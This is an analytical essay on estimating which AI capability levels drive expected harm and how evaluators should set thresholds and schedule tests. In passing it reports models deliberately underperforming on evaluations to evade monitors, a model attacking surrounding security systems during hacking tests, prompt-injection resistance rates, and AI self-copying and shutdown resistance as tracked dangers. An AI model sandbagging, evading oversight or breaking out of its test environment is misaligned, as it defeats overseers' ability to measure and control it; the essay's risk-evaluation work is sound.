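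The dominant range also depends on the scale, because the scale determines which range is narrowest. Suppose deaths are spread evenly over the doublings within each band. The narrowest range that accounts for 40% of deaths is then 1 to 8 hours if we measure width in hours, but any two doublings between 8 and 64 hours if we measure it in doublings. Gan's assumption that three-quarters of the hazard lies in the upper half of the capability scale has a similar problem, since stretching part of the scale would change which systems are in the upper half.

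### When harm needs two abilities together

Suppose saboteurs can black out a city only if AI helps them both break into control computers and plan the operation. A system with both abilities causes 100 expected deaths, and a system with only one causes none. If we measure an ability's contribution by the harm that removing it would prevent, each ability contributes 100%, and the contributions sum to 200%.

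Nuclear engineers use importance measures, such as how much the risk of an accident would fall if a given pump never failed, and they don't expect the results for all the parts to add up to 100%. Each result still shows how much a perfect fix for that part would reduce the risk, but it can't be treated as that part's share of the total.

The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, does divide the total into slices. It adds the abilities one at a time in every possible order, records how much harm each one adds when it arrives, and averages the results. For two abilities A and B,

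A's contribution = ½ [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)],

where v is the expected harm from a system with the abilities in brackets. In the blackout example, each ability gets 50 deaths. If breaking in alone caused 30 deaths, planning alone caused 10 and both together caused 100, removing the first would prevent 90 deaths and removing the second would prevent 70. Their Shapley values would be 60 and 40, which add up to 100.

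Suppose instead that either ability alone is enough to cause all 100 deaths. Removing one then prevents no deaths, but the Shapley values are still 50 and 50, the same as when both abilities are needed. Someone deciding where to spend money therefore needs to know more than the split, because it doesn't show whether one safeguard would eliminate the danger or two are needed.

The result also depends on how analysts list the abilities. If they split "breaking in" into finding a flaw and exploiting it, and the attack needs both, each of the three necessary abilities gets a third of the harm. Planning's share then falls from 50% to 33%, even though the attack is the same. The Epoch index has a similar weakness. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would in effect double its weight.

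Shapley values divide harm among abilities rather than capability levels, and calculating them requires analysts to estimate the harm from systems that may never exist, such as an expert hacker that can't plan. Suppose AI can cause blackouts only if it can both plan and break into computer systems, and it learns to plan at level 3 and to break in at level 5. The expected-harm calculation correctly assigns the blackouts to systems at level 5 and above, even though the ability to break in is only part of the cause.

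### What the alternatives cost

The simplest alternative is a separate scale for each route to harm. OpenAI rates models separately for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both meet the Critical threshold for cyber and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, but only Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement. Those ratings could still fit on one scale if Astra ranked above Sol and the self-improvement threshold fell between them. The test scores fit less well, because OpenAI calls these its most capable released models for cybersecurity, while Zvi notes that results on the High-level biology tests fell slightly. He worries that the models may be deliberately underperforming, so their biology capability might not have fallen.

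Using a separate scale for each route to harm takes more work, because each route needs its own difficult tasks, human comparisons and harm estimates. Level 3 in biology also has no particular relation to level 3 in hacking, so adding up harm across routes by level would be meaningless. Analysts can instead estimate the harm from each named model through each route, then add those estimates to get a total for that model.

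A capability profile lists a model's scores on many abilities without combining them. The checklist that Wisakanto and colleagues give assessors also covers tools and access, which would capture harness effects that can't be identified from a model's name. Much of the test data for a profile already exists. But if one model is better at biology and another at hacking, neither is at the higher level, so there may be no single capability range to call dominant. Using a profile to assess harm also requires an estimate of what each combination of abilities could do.

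Analysts can fill that gap by estimating harm as a function of several variables. They replace h(c) with h(c₁, c₂), where c₁ might be hacking ability and c₂ planning ability, and estimate exposure for each combination as well. This function can represent the blackout example, where harm is high only when both abilities are high. However, the number of questions grows quickly. SaferAI's 50 questions per expert about ransomware would become 250 with two abilities at five levels each, and 1,250 with three.

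Simplifying assumptions can reduce the number of questions needed. If each factor in the attack depended on only one ability, 50 questions would again be enough. Analysts could also assume that the weakest necessary ability limits the harm. Checking either assumption requires models that are strong in one ability and weak in another. Such models are scarce because abilities tend to rise together, which makes a single index work but also makes the effect of each ability hard to isolate.

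### When one index is good enough

If the models that people use all lie close to one path, from weak at everything to strong at everything, analysts only need to estimate harm along that path, and the index can label points on it. Researchers could test this by comparing the estimated harm from models with similar index scores through one route, such as cyberattack. If harm differs little between models with similar scores but greatly between index levels, the index is adequate for that route. A twofold error from using one number would hardly matter when estimates of the harm itself from people and language models differ tenfold.

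An index is therefore suitable for broad questions, such as whether most expected harm comes from systems above or below today's best, as long as analysts keep test conditions the same and use named models as reference points. It becomes misleading when someone deliberately changes one ability without changing the rest to match. For example, a developer might remove dangerous biology from a model's training data and barely change its overall score. A small company might train a mediocre general model to excel at one dangerous task. A general index would make the first model look more dangerous than it is and the second look safer.

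## How much do rare, very large losses and uncertain estimates decide the result?

A capability level with a small chance of causing an enormous loss can contribute most to expected harm, even if a weaker level does more damage in four years out of five. Uncertainty about how dangerous a level is can have the same effect, because expected harm is an average that includes the possibility that the danger is far greater than it seems.

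### When the median and the mean disagree

Suppose two capability levels have the same exposure, and the loss each causes in a year follows a lognormal distribution. This means that the logarithm of the loss follows the familiar bell curve. The distribution has a median and a spread, σ, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm. If σ is 0.5, about two-thirds of yearly losses lie within a factor of 1.6 of the median. If σ is 2.5, that factor is 12. The mean is

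mean = median × e^(σ²/2).

The table applies this formula to invented numbers.

| | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Median yearly loss | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| σ | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Mean yearly loss | $1.1 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Share of the mean from the worst 1% of years | 3% | 57% |
| Chance of causing the larger loss in a given year | 82% | 18% |

The high level's mean harm is twice the low level's and makes up 67% of expected harm, although its median harm is only a tenth of the low level's. More than half of the high level's mean comes from the worst 1% of years, when losses exceed $34 billion.

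There is a 37% chance that a century of records would include none of those years, and the high level's average loss over such a century would be about $1 billion, slightly less than the low level's. The result is also very sensitive to σ. The high level's mean would be $0.7 billion if its σ were 2 and $9 billion if its σ were 3.

### Bad luck and ignorance

A large σ can reflect real variation, because most attacks fail and a few do great damage, or ignorance of how dangerous a typical year is. Suppose that for the high level, variation from year to year has a σ of 1.5 and uncertainty about the median has a σ of 2. The combined σ is then 2.5, since 1.5² + 2² = 2.5².

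Random variation in losses and uncertainty about the median affect expected harm in the same way, but they behave differently over time. Good and bad luck tend to average out over many years. An error in the estimated median does not, because if the true median is ten times the estimate, every year is more dangerous than expected. Research can reduce uncertainty about the median, but it can't reduce the random variation.

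If researchers confirmed that the high level's median was $0.1 billion, only the year-to-year variation would remain, and the mean would fall to $0.3 billion. But they might find that the median was much higher. Averaged over all possible findings, the mean is still $2.3 billion, so the high level accounts for 67% of expected harm on present knowledge. However, there is only a 26% chance that it would turn out to have the larger expected loss.

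### Is least known about the highest levels?

The cyber study gives some evidence that uncertainty grows with capability. Murray and colleagues found that, in almost all nine scenarios, the range of estimated losses widened as AI became more capable. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts disagreed more about quantities as the tasks became harder. Very high losses also became more prominent in their estimates at higher capability levels, and the mean was higher than three-quarters of the simulated values. The experts were estimating the effects of abilities that nobody had yet seen. The language model's estimates, which were the only ones for the other eight scenarios, showed no such pattern and were most certain about the AI of 2025, so the study may understate the chance of extreme losses at high capability levels.

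When experts disagree this much, one of them can determine the mean. Suppose eight experts expect a loss of $10 million and a ninth expects $1 billion. The mean is $120 million, and the ninth expert's estimate accounts for 93% of it. Giving one estimate that much influence is reasonable if it might be right, but a careless estimate would affect the mean just as much.

Righetti's model of lone biological attackers also has very wide ranges.

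| | Median estimate of expected deaths per year | 90% interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2,000 | 146–35,000 | 240 |
| AI that coaches laboratory work and planning | 14,000 | 1,200–305,000 | 254 |
| AI that also helps find viruses | 50,000 | 3,000–984,000 | 328 |

These intervals reflect uncertainty about the expected number of deaths, not variation from year to year. In most years, nobody would die in such an epidemic. If the estimates for the AI coach followed a lognormal distribution with an interval this wide, their mean would be about 58,000 deaths a year, four times the median. Roughly half of that mean would come from the 5% of simulations with the highest estimates.

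The relative width of the intervals grows only a little with capability, so the mean and the median probably rank the three cases in the same order. Righetti's reviewers were, if anything, relatively less uncertain about the AI coach, with a typical interval of 550 to 250,000 deaths with it and 100 to 68,000 without it. The biological estimates therefore show that uncertainty can raise a mean, but they barely support the idea that it does so most for more capable systems.

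Risk estimates outside AI can also have huge ranges. According to *Validation of seismic probabilistic risk assessments of nuclear power plants*, estimates of the chance that an earthquake will damage a reactor core can span three orders of magnitude or more. Righetti's intervals are narrower, but this does not show better knowledge, because an interval covers only the uncertainties included in the model.

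The same work, from Johns Hopkins University, acknowledges that such wide ranges cast doubt on the method's credibility. But in tests on three plants, changing the assumed shape of the fragility curves changed the mean chance of an accident by a factor of two at most, and several other assumptions about equipment had similarly small effects. The hazard curves had a large effect on the spread of the estimates, so engineers know which part of the calculation most needs better evidence. They are also estimating the chance of one defined event, whereas the size of an AI catastrophe could vary by a factor of thousands.

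### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues asked a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate the chance of extreme harm directly. The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025 and saw one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. For each kind of risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.

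Substantial harm included 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million. Severe harm went up to a million deaths or $10 billion in losses. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion did not fit any class. The researchers had raised the financial limit for catastrophe from $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

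The experts gave 18 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years if existing practices continue. The table shows the five of these with the highest average severity.

| Kind of risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
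| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Average severity does not show how likely a catastrophe is. Dangerous capabilities and false information have almost the same average severity, but the chance of catastrophe is two-thirds higher for dangerous capabilities. The severity score also treats every step between classes as equal, although moving from substantial to catastrophic harm can increase deaths more than ten-thousandfold.

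The experts also disagreed most about the catastrophic class, especially about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong aims. The percentages are averages, so a worried minority can raise them considerably. Specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually concerned.

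The 18 figures also do not show how likely it is that at least one catastrophe will happen. If all 18 risks had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If most of the answers reflected the same few disasters, it could be little more than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. Some categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk.

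#### Why this does not rank capability levels

Each kind of risk covers many levels of AI capability, so ranking the kinds doesn't show which levels contribute most to expected harm. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, includes both government weapons programmes and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. Suppose experts expected 60 deaths from weapons and 40 from false information. With that same ranking, today's systems could account for 80% of the deaths (50 from weapons and 30 from false information) or only 20% (10 from each).

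The experts also had to make their own assumptions about how capable AI would become by 2030. Someone who gave a 20% chance of catastrophe might have thought that current systems were already very dangerous, or that much stronger ones would arrive soon. A survey could separate these views by asking for the chance of catastrophe if AI never became more capable than a named model, then asking the same question about stronger systems.

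### Deaths, money or extinction

The catastrophic class has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills a million people counts the same as human extinction. This can hide most of the expected deaths. A 10% chance of a million deaths is 100,000 expected deaths. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments in which the estimated chance of a catastrophe killing more than 800 million people by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, which is at least 80,000 to 2.8 million expected deaths. The comparison is rough because different people answered different questions, but the rarer disaster could easily account for more expected deaths.

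The choice of measure can also change which capability level dominates, as these invented figures show.

| Capability level | Expected financial loss | Expected deaths short of extinction | Chance of extinction | Total expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | $50 billion | 2,000 | None | 2,000 |
| Slightly stronger | $30 billion | 20,000 | 1 in a million | 28,000 |
| Far stronger | $10 billion | 3,000 | 2 in a million | 19,000 |

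Today's systems account for 56% of the financial loss, slightly stronger ones for 57% of the deaths, and far stronger ones for 67% of the chance of extinction. The total counts extinction as eight billion deaths.

Some people also count the future lives that extinction would prevent. If that number is 800 billion, far stronger systems account for 66% of expected lives lost. Assuming even more future lives hardly changes this share, because it already depends almost entirely on the chance of extinction. Counting other permanent losses would change the share. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be as bad as more than 100 million deaths, and systems too weak to threaten extinction might still help someone impose it.

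Combining deaths and money requires a value for each death. Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. The expert panel put a million deaths and $100 billion at the same limit, which would imply $100,000 each if we used the limit as an exchange rate. Suppose one level of AI causes $50 billion in cyber losses and another causes 10,000 deaths from disease. The deaths are the greater harm at $8 million each, but at $100,000 each the cyber losses are 50 times as large. Analysts can keep this choice visible by reporting deaths and money separately.

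### Are the numbers too weak to use?

Some critics reject such calculations altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls the probabilities "pseudo-quantification" that makes speculation look like evidence. The essay accepts that concrete evidence of an existential threat may come too late, but points out that governments cannot prepare for every imaginable threat, such as an alien invasion. The lognormal example partly supports the objection to these probabilities, because the level that contributes most depends on whether σ is 2 or 2.5, and nobody could measure σ that precisely for a system that does not yet exist.

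The objection does not show that very capable systems contribute little to expected harm, though. A government that ignores them because the estimates are poor is still acting as if their contribution were small. The sensible response is to find out which conclusions hold despite the uncertainty.

Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when estimates span several orders of magnitude. Bates puts the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. The mean is still the right quantity for expected harm, however hard it is to estimate, although it gives a poor picture of the most likely situation. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 20%. An insurer covering many unrelated risks of this kind would see catastrophes 8.6% of the time, and would go bankrupt if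 it charged for 1%.

#### Ranges for shares

Analysts can also give a range for each capability level's share of the total harm, which is sometimes known much more precisely than the harm itself. For example, the number of people willing to attack may be uncertain by a factor of 100, but if it scales the harm from every level equally, it cancels out when we divide one level's harm by the total. Calculating shares from separate ranges for each level would miss this. It is better for analysts to calculate the shares within each run of a simulation, using one expert's answers for every level in that run, because an expert who is pessimistic about one level will probably be pessimistic about the next.

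#### Several models

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe expected that analyzing AI risk would require several models rather than a single best one. Models that give different damage estimates may still be consistent enough to guide the choice of a protection. Setting a limit on acceptable risk is harder because it requires cautious upper estimates of the damage.

Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Models of AI catastrophe have no such record, and a simple average of them would mostly reflect the most extreme one. Even agreement among the models is weak evidence if they all leave out the same thing, such as how attackers respond to new safeguards.

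#### Limits on the largest losses

Another approach is to cap yearly losses and see whether the ranking changes. In the lognormal example, counting every yearly loss above $100 billion as $100 billion lowers the high level's mean from $2.3 billion to $1.7 billion. With a $20 billion cap, the two levels are about equal, and with a $10 billion cap, the low level is ahead. The claim that the high level contributes more therefore depends on yearly losses above $20 billion being about as likely as the distribution implies, which experts can debate more usefully than the value of σ.

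A cap on losses needs a reason, because one set low for convenience would remove the catastrophes that the calculation is supposed to include. Deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive, but that limit is too high to settle most comparisons. Murray and colleagues give every quantity a finite maximum, which rules out impossible values, but they derive it from the experts' answers, not from a physical limit.

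#### How often each level comes out on top

Analysts can also report how often each level dominates across their simulations. Each run should draw one possible state of the world and calculate the expected harm from each level in it, so that differences between runs reflect uncertainty about the world rather than chance events in a single year. In the lognormal example, the low level alone accounts for at least 80% of expected harm in 48% of runs, and the high level alone does so in 9%. In the remaining 43%, the dominant range includes both levels. Reporting only the high level's 67% share of the overall mean would hide the fact that the low level is about five times as likely to dominate alone.

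## Which capability levels should evaluators test most?

A capability test is most useful when its result could change an important decision. Evaluators should therefore focus on levels that a model may or may not have reached, which are often not the levels that contribute most to expected harm. If a developer already knows that a model can find serious software flaws and has installed the safeguards for that ability, another test confirming the ability adds no protection.

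### What a test result is worth

The value of a test is how much it lowers the expected cost of the best decision. Suppose a developer doesn't know which of three capability levels a new model has reached. Each level needs its own safeguard, which costs $1 billion and removes all the harm that level would otherwise cause. The numbers are invented, and we assume the test is always accurate.

| Level | Chance that the model has reached it | Loss if it has, without the safeguard | Expected harm without the safeguard | Best choice without a test | Value of the test |
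|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 98% | $5 billion | $4.9 billion | Install | $0.02 billion |
| Middle | 40% | $8 billion | $3.2 billion | Install | $0.6 billion |
| Higher | 0.1% | $200 billion | $0.2 billion | Do not install | $0.2 billion |

Of the three levels, the lowest has the most expected harm but is the least useful to test. The developer would install the safeguard there even without a test, because it costs $1 billion and the expected harm is $4.9 billion. A test saves money only in the 2% of cases where the model has not reached the level. The developer would also install the safeguard at the middle level, but there is a 60% chance that the model doesn't need it, so a test saves $0.6 billion on average. At the highest level, the safeguard costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent, so the developer would not install it without a test. A test would detect the rare case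 where the model has reached that level, and so prevent nearly all of the $0.2 billion in expected harm.

In general, let p be the chance that the model has reached a level, L the loss if it has, and C the cost of the safeguard. If L is greater than C, a perfect test is worth

min(C, pL) − pC,

where min means the smaller of the two amounts. This value peaks when p equals C/L, the point at which installing the safeguard and leaving it out look equally good. For the higher level, that happens at a probability of 0.5%, and the test would then be worth almost $1 billion, five times as much as at 0.1%. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities to within a factor of five, so the higher level could easily deserve more testing than the middle one.

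Testing at the middle level saves the developer from buying a safeguard that the model doesn't need, while testing at the higher level prevents harm. A regulator who cared only about harm would therefore test the higher level first.

This assumes that developers install a safeguard whenever the expected harm exceeds the cost. A company that pays for the safeguard while other people suffer most of the harm may prefer to wait for proof. If it acts only after a test shows that the model has reached a level, the test is worth p × (L − C) to society. That is $3.9 billion at the lower level, $2.8 billion at the middle one and $0.2 billion at the higher one, which ranks the levels in the same order as expected harm. So evaluators need to know what developers would do without a test before choosing which levels to test.

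### Missed abilities and false alarms

Real tests sometimes miss an ability that a model has or report one that it lacks. The table shows the value of the example test if it falsely flags 10% of models below the level and misses some of the models that have reached it.

| Level | Perfect test | Misses 10% | Misses 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | $0.02 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Middle | $0.6 billion | $0.26 billion | Nothing |
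| Higher | $0.2 billion | $0.08 billion | $0.04 billion |

At the lower level, a reassuring test result should no longer persuade anyone to leave out the safeguard. Even after a reassuring result from the better of the two imperfect tests, there is an 84% chance that the model has reached that level.

At the middle level, the test becomes worthless once it misses more than about 19% of capable models. A developer who trusted a test that misses 30% would do worse than with no test, because its costs and the remaining harm would average $1.3 billion instead of $1 billion. Reducing the misses from 30% to 10% is worth $0.26 billion, more than a perfect test of the higher level. Improving a poor test can therefore be a better use of money than adding a new one.

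At the higher level, about 99% of alarms are false because so few models have reached it. The developer should still respond to an alarm, since a 0.9% chance of losing $200 billion justifies spending $1 billion.

Evaluators are more likely to miss dangerous abilities when models hide them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection. This does not show that Astra hid anything in ordinary tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says evaluators could either find a way of testing that overcomes the underperformance or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Assuming a limit leads to more false alarms but fewer misses, which is worthwhile when the possible loss is much larger than the burden of the safeguard.

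#### Testing the safeguard instead

When a model has almost certainly reached a level, evaluators can usually learn more by testing the safeguard for that level than by testing the model's capability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the safeguard for the lower level does nothing, and that a $0.5 billion repair would fix it. Without a test, the developer should buy the repair, because the expected harm without it is $0.98 billion. A perfect test of the safeguard would save $0.4 billion on average by letting the developer skip the repair when it isn't needed. A perfect test of the model's capability would save a twentieth as much.

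OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards as well as its abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

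If n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A hundred tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 3%, which would be far too high for a model that millions of people use. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

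### Where companies set their thresholds

Companies concentrate their testing around their capability thresholds. OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one for automated research.

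The OpenAI definitions below come from the 2025 framework, which the company has been rewriting since August 2026. The Anthropic definitions took effect in July 2026.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021 | Significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree |
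| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering of a biological threat without people | Lets a well-funded team do without one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need |
| Automated AI research | Critical: outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Could replace all of the company's research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
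| Cyberattack | High: removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. Critical: attacks many well-defended systems without human direction | No separate threshold |

The biological thresholds are well placed if Righetti's model of lone attackers is roughly right. In that model, the group contributing most to the risk could change at two points, and both companies have a threshold near each of them.

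The thresholds for AI research are harder to compare because the companies measure speed against different baselines. Anthropic's doubling would probably come well before OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, leaving more time to prepare. The extra time matters if Greenblatt is right that risk rises steeply as AI takes over AI research. Anthropic also suggests it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger less demanding safeguards.

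The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but a test is less useful when the company can carry on whatever the result. Publishing the results restores some of that usefulness, because governments and defenders can act on them.

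#### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company responded by isolating the places where it tested the model, restricting access to networks and tools, and pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. It released the model on 3 September.

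Acting before the result was certain fits the calculation above. If a dangerous model could do 100 times as much harm as the controls would, the controls are worth having whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. Further tests could then add little to the case for tighter internal security, but they still mattered for deciding when to release the model and who should have access to its full hacking abilities. However, OpenAI expected its checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems.

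The 2025 framework had directed OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet done so at the time. OpenAI ultimately delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its protections and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. A company that wants to settle on safeguards before it needs them has to test for a capability level well before its models reach it.

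### Safety margins and the time between tests

A developer can allow for progress between tests by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose capability rises by r points a month, tests take place every T months, and safeguards take D months to install. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger just after a test, so the developer notices T months later and finishes the safeguards D months after that. If a test can also underestimate capability by e points, the trigger has to lie below the dangerous level by

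r × (T + D) + e.

The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year on the Epoch index. Suppose that systems become dangerous at 180 points, tests take place every three months, safeguards take two months to install, and test scores may be 3 points too low. The developer then needs a margin of 8.8 points, so it should start work on safeguards when a model scores about 171. If progress became twice as fast, it would have to start at about 165. Keeping the threshold at 171 would require a test every two weeks, because installation would use up most of the margin.

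Capability doesn't rise smoothly, though. A better harness can raise a model's abilities overnight, so a sensible margin includes room for a jump.

#### How often should evaluators test?

Testing more often costs more, but shortens the time during which a dangerous model can operate without safeguards. Suppose a model will reach a dangerous level at some unknown time in the next Y months, each test costs k, and each month without safeguards causes h in expected harm. Tests every T months cost kY/T in total, and on average the developer discovers the danger T/2 months late. The total cost is lowest when

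T = √(2kY / h).

If a test costs $2 million, the period is 12 months and each unguarded month causes $48 million in expected harm, the best interval between tests is one month. If the harm were four times as large, the best interval would be two weeks, so a level that is four times as harmful should be tested only twice as often. With the original harm but only a one-in-four chance that the model would reach the level at all, the best interval would be two months.

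Companies commit to longer intervals. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. At the recent pace, the best models gain 7 points on the Epoch index in six months, which is most of the margin in the example. In the first version of its framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind tied testing to progress as well as time. It aimed to test again whenever effective computing power had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning.

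Developers could decide when to run a full set of tests by constantly repeating a simpler measurement. OpenAI has proposed basing shared capability limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, in combination with other evaluations. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer who relied on it alone could miss the kind of improvement that makes a model better at long attacks. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

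### Should limits on risk decide the thresholds?

A capability threshold needs a justification, which could come from a risk threshold, a limit on the probability or expected size of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use risk models to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit. Companies would base most of their decisions on the resulting capability threshold. The amount of computing used in training would serve only to identify models that need a closer look.

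The paper gives several reasons to start from risk. Setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk its new model poses is acceptable. A common limit also helps companies divide safety spending consistently between dangers, and lets them replace a safeguard with a better one without changing the goal. American nuclear regulators already use risk limits indirectly, to work out which safety measures are adequate, and the paper favours the same approach for AI.

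The main objection to a firm limit on risk is that AI risk estimates are still highly unreliable. Such a limit would also reward companies for producing low estimates. Someone would have to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, and the paper argues that regulators are the most legitimate people to do so. It concludes that risk thresholds should inform decisions and capability thresholds but not determine either by themselves.

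Suppose a regulator accepts 20 expected deaths a year, and a risk model estimates 2 deaths a year from systems at 150 points on the Epoch index, with the number quadrupling every 10 points. The regulator would set the threshold at about 167 points, where the estimate reaches 20. If the true harm is ten times as high at every level, the threshold should have been 150, so it is almost 17 points too high, or about 14 months of progress at the recent pace.

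A tenfold error is realistic, since human experts and a language model differed by that much on ordinary ransomware. But if harm rose tenfold every 10 points, the same error would move the threshold by only 10 points. Errors in estimating harm therefore move the threshold less where harm rises steeply with capability. Evaluators who can't accurately measure the harm at any level may still be able to estimate how steeply it rises, which would help them decide how large a margin the threshold needs.

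*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises leaving enough margin to cover errors in numerical estimates and supplementing those estimates with qualitative assessments. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks companies that sign its safety chapter to use state-of-the-art methods to model each serious risk they identify, starting from scenarios of how the harm could happen. They must then estimate the risk's probability and severity, though not necessarily as numbers.

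The Code also requires signatories to define risk tiers in terms of capability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must add a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability and for tests that miss some of what a model can do. These rules push companies to consider capability levels above those of their current models, where testing can be highly valuable even though expected harm is low.

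### Where tests run out

Evaluators have the fewest tests for the most capable systems. In the set of tasks that METR used before its November 2026 update, only five of 228 took people 16 hours or longer. If those five were a random sample of tasks that long, a model that completed all of them could still have a true success rate as low as 48% on such tasks. Running the model six times on each task does little to reduce this uncertainty, because repeated attempts don't measure performance on tasks outside the set.

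Evaluators also have to replace tests that strong models have saturated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. This is strong evidence that Astra's ability exceeded what the old test could measure, but the new test covers so few flaws that a successor could soon saturate it too.

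Tests of safeguards also saturate, and the last few points matter most in these tests. Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to take control of it through instructions hidden in web pages and other outside material, compared with 96.23% for the earlier model. That gain of less than four points cut the failure rate by a factor of 18. OpenAI has dropped two older tests of this kind because recent models had saturated them. Evaluators will need many more attempts or harder attacks to tell whether the next model is safer.

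Companies leave some gaps because they test what is easiest to measure. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework therefore covers only specific, named dangers.

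OpenAI studies several dangers that don't meet all five conditions, including long periods of independent action, AI systems that copy themselves and resist shutdown, attempts to undermine safeguards, and help with nuclear weapons. The company handles persuasion outside the framework, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Several of these abilities are central to loss of control, so the most extreme outcomes may depend on the abilities that companies measure least well.

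### Concentrated or broad testing?

Concentrating on a few known dangers lets evaluators make the tests realistic, repeat them often enough to reduce errors, and agree beforehand on how to respond to each result. Broad testing, in which people explore a model without a fixed list of dangers, seldom produces a clear pass or fail, and much of what it finds will be harmless.

But concentrated tests can't find a danger that nobody has listed. Ziosi and colleagues call the methods for anticipating misuse immature, especially for general-purpose systems, whose abilities depend on prompts, tools and the other software around them. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the problem, because the danger came from a test of the agents' hacking skill.

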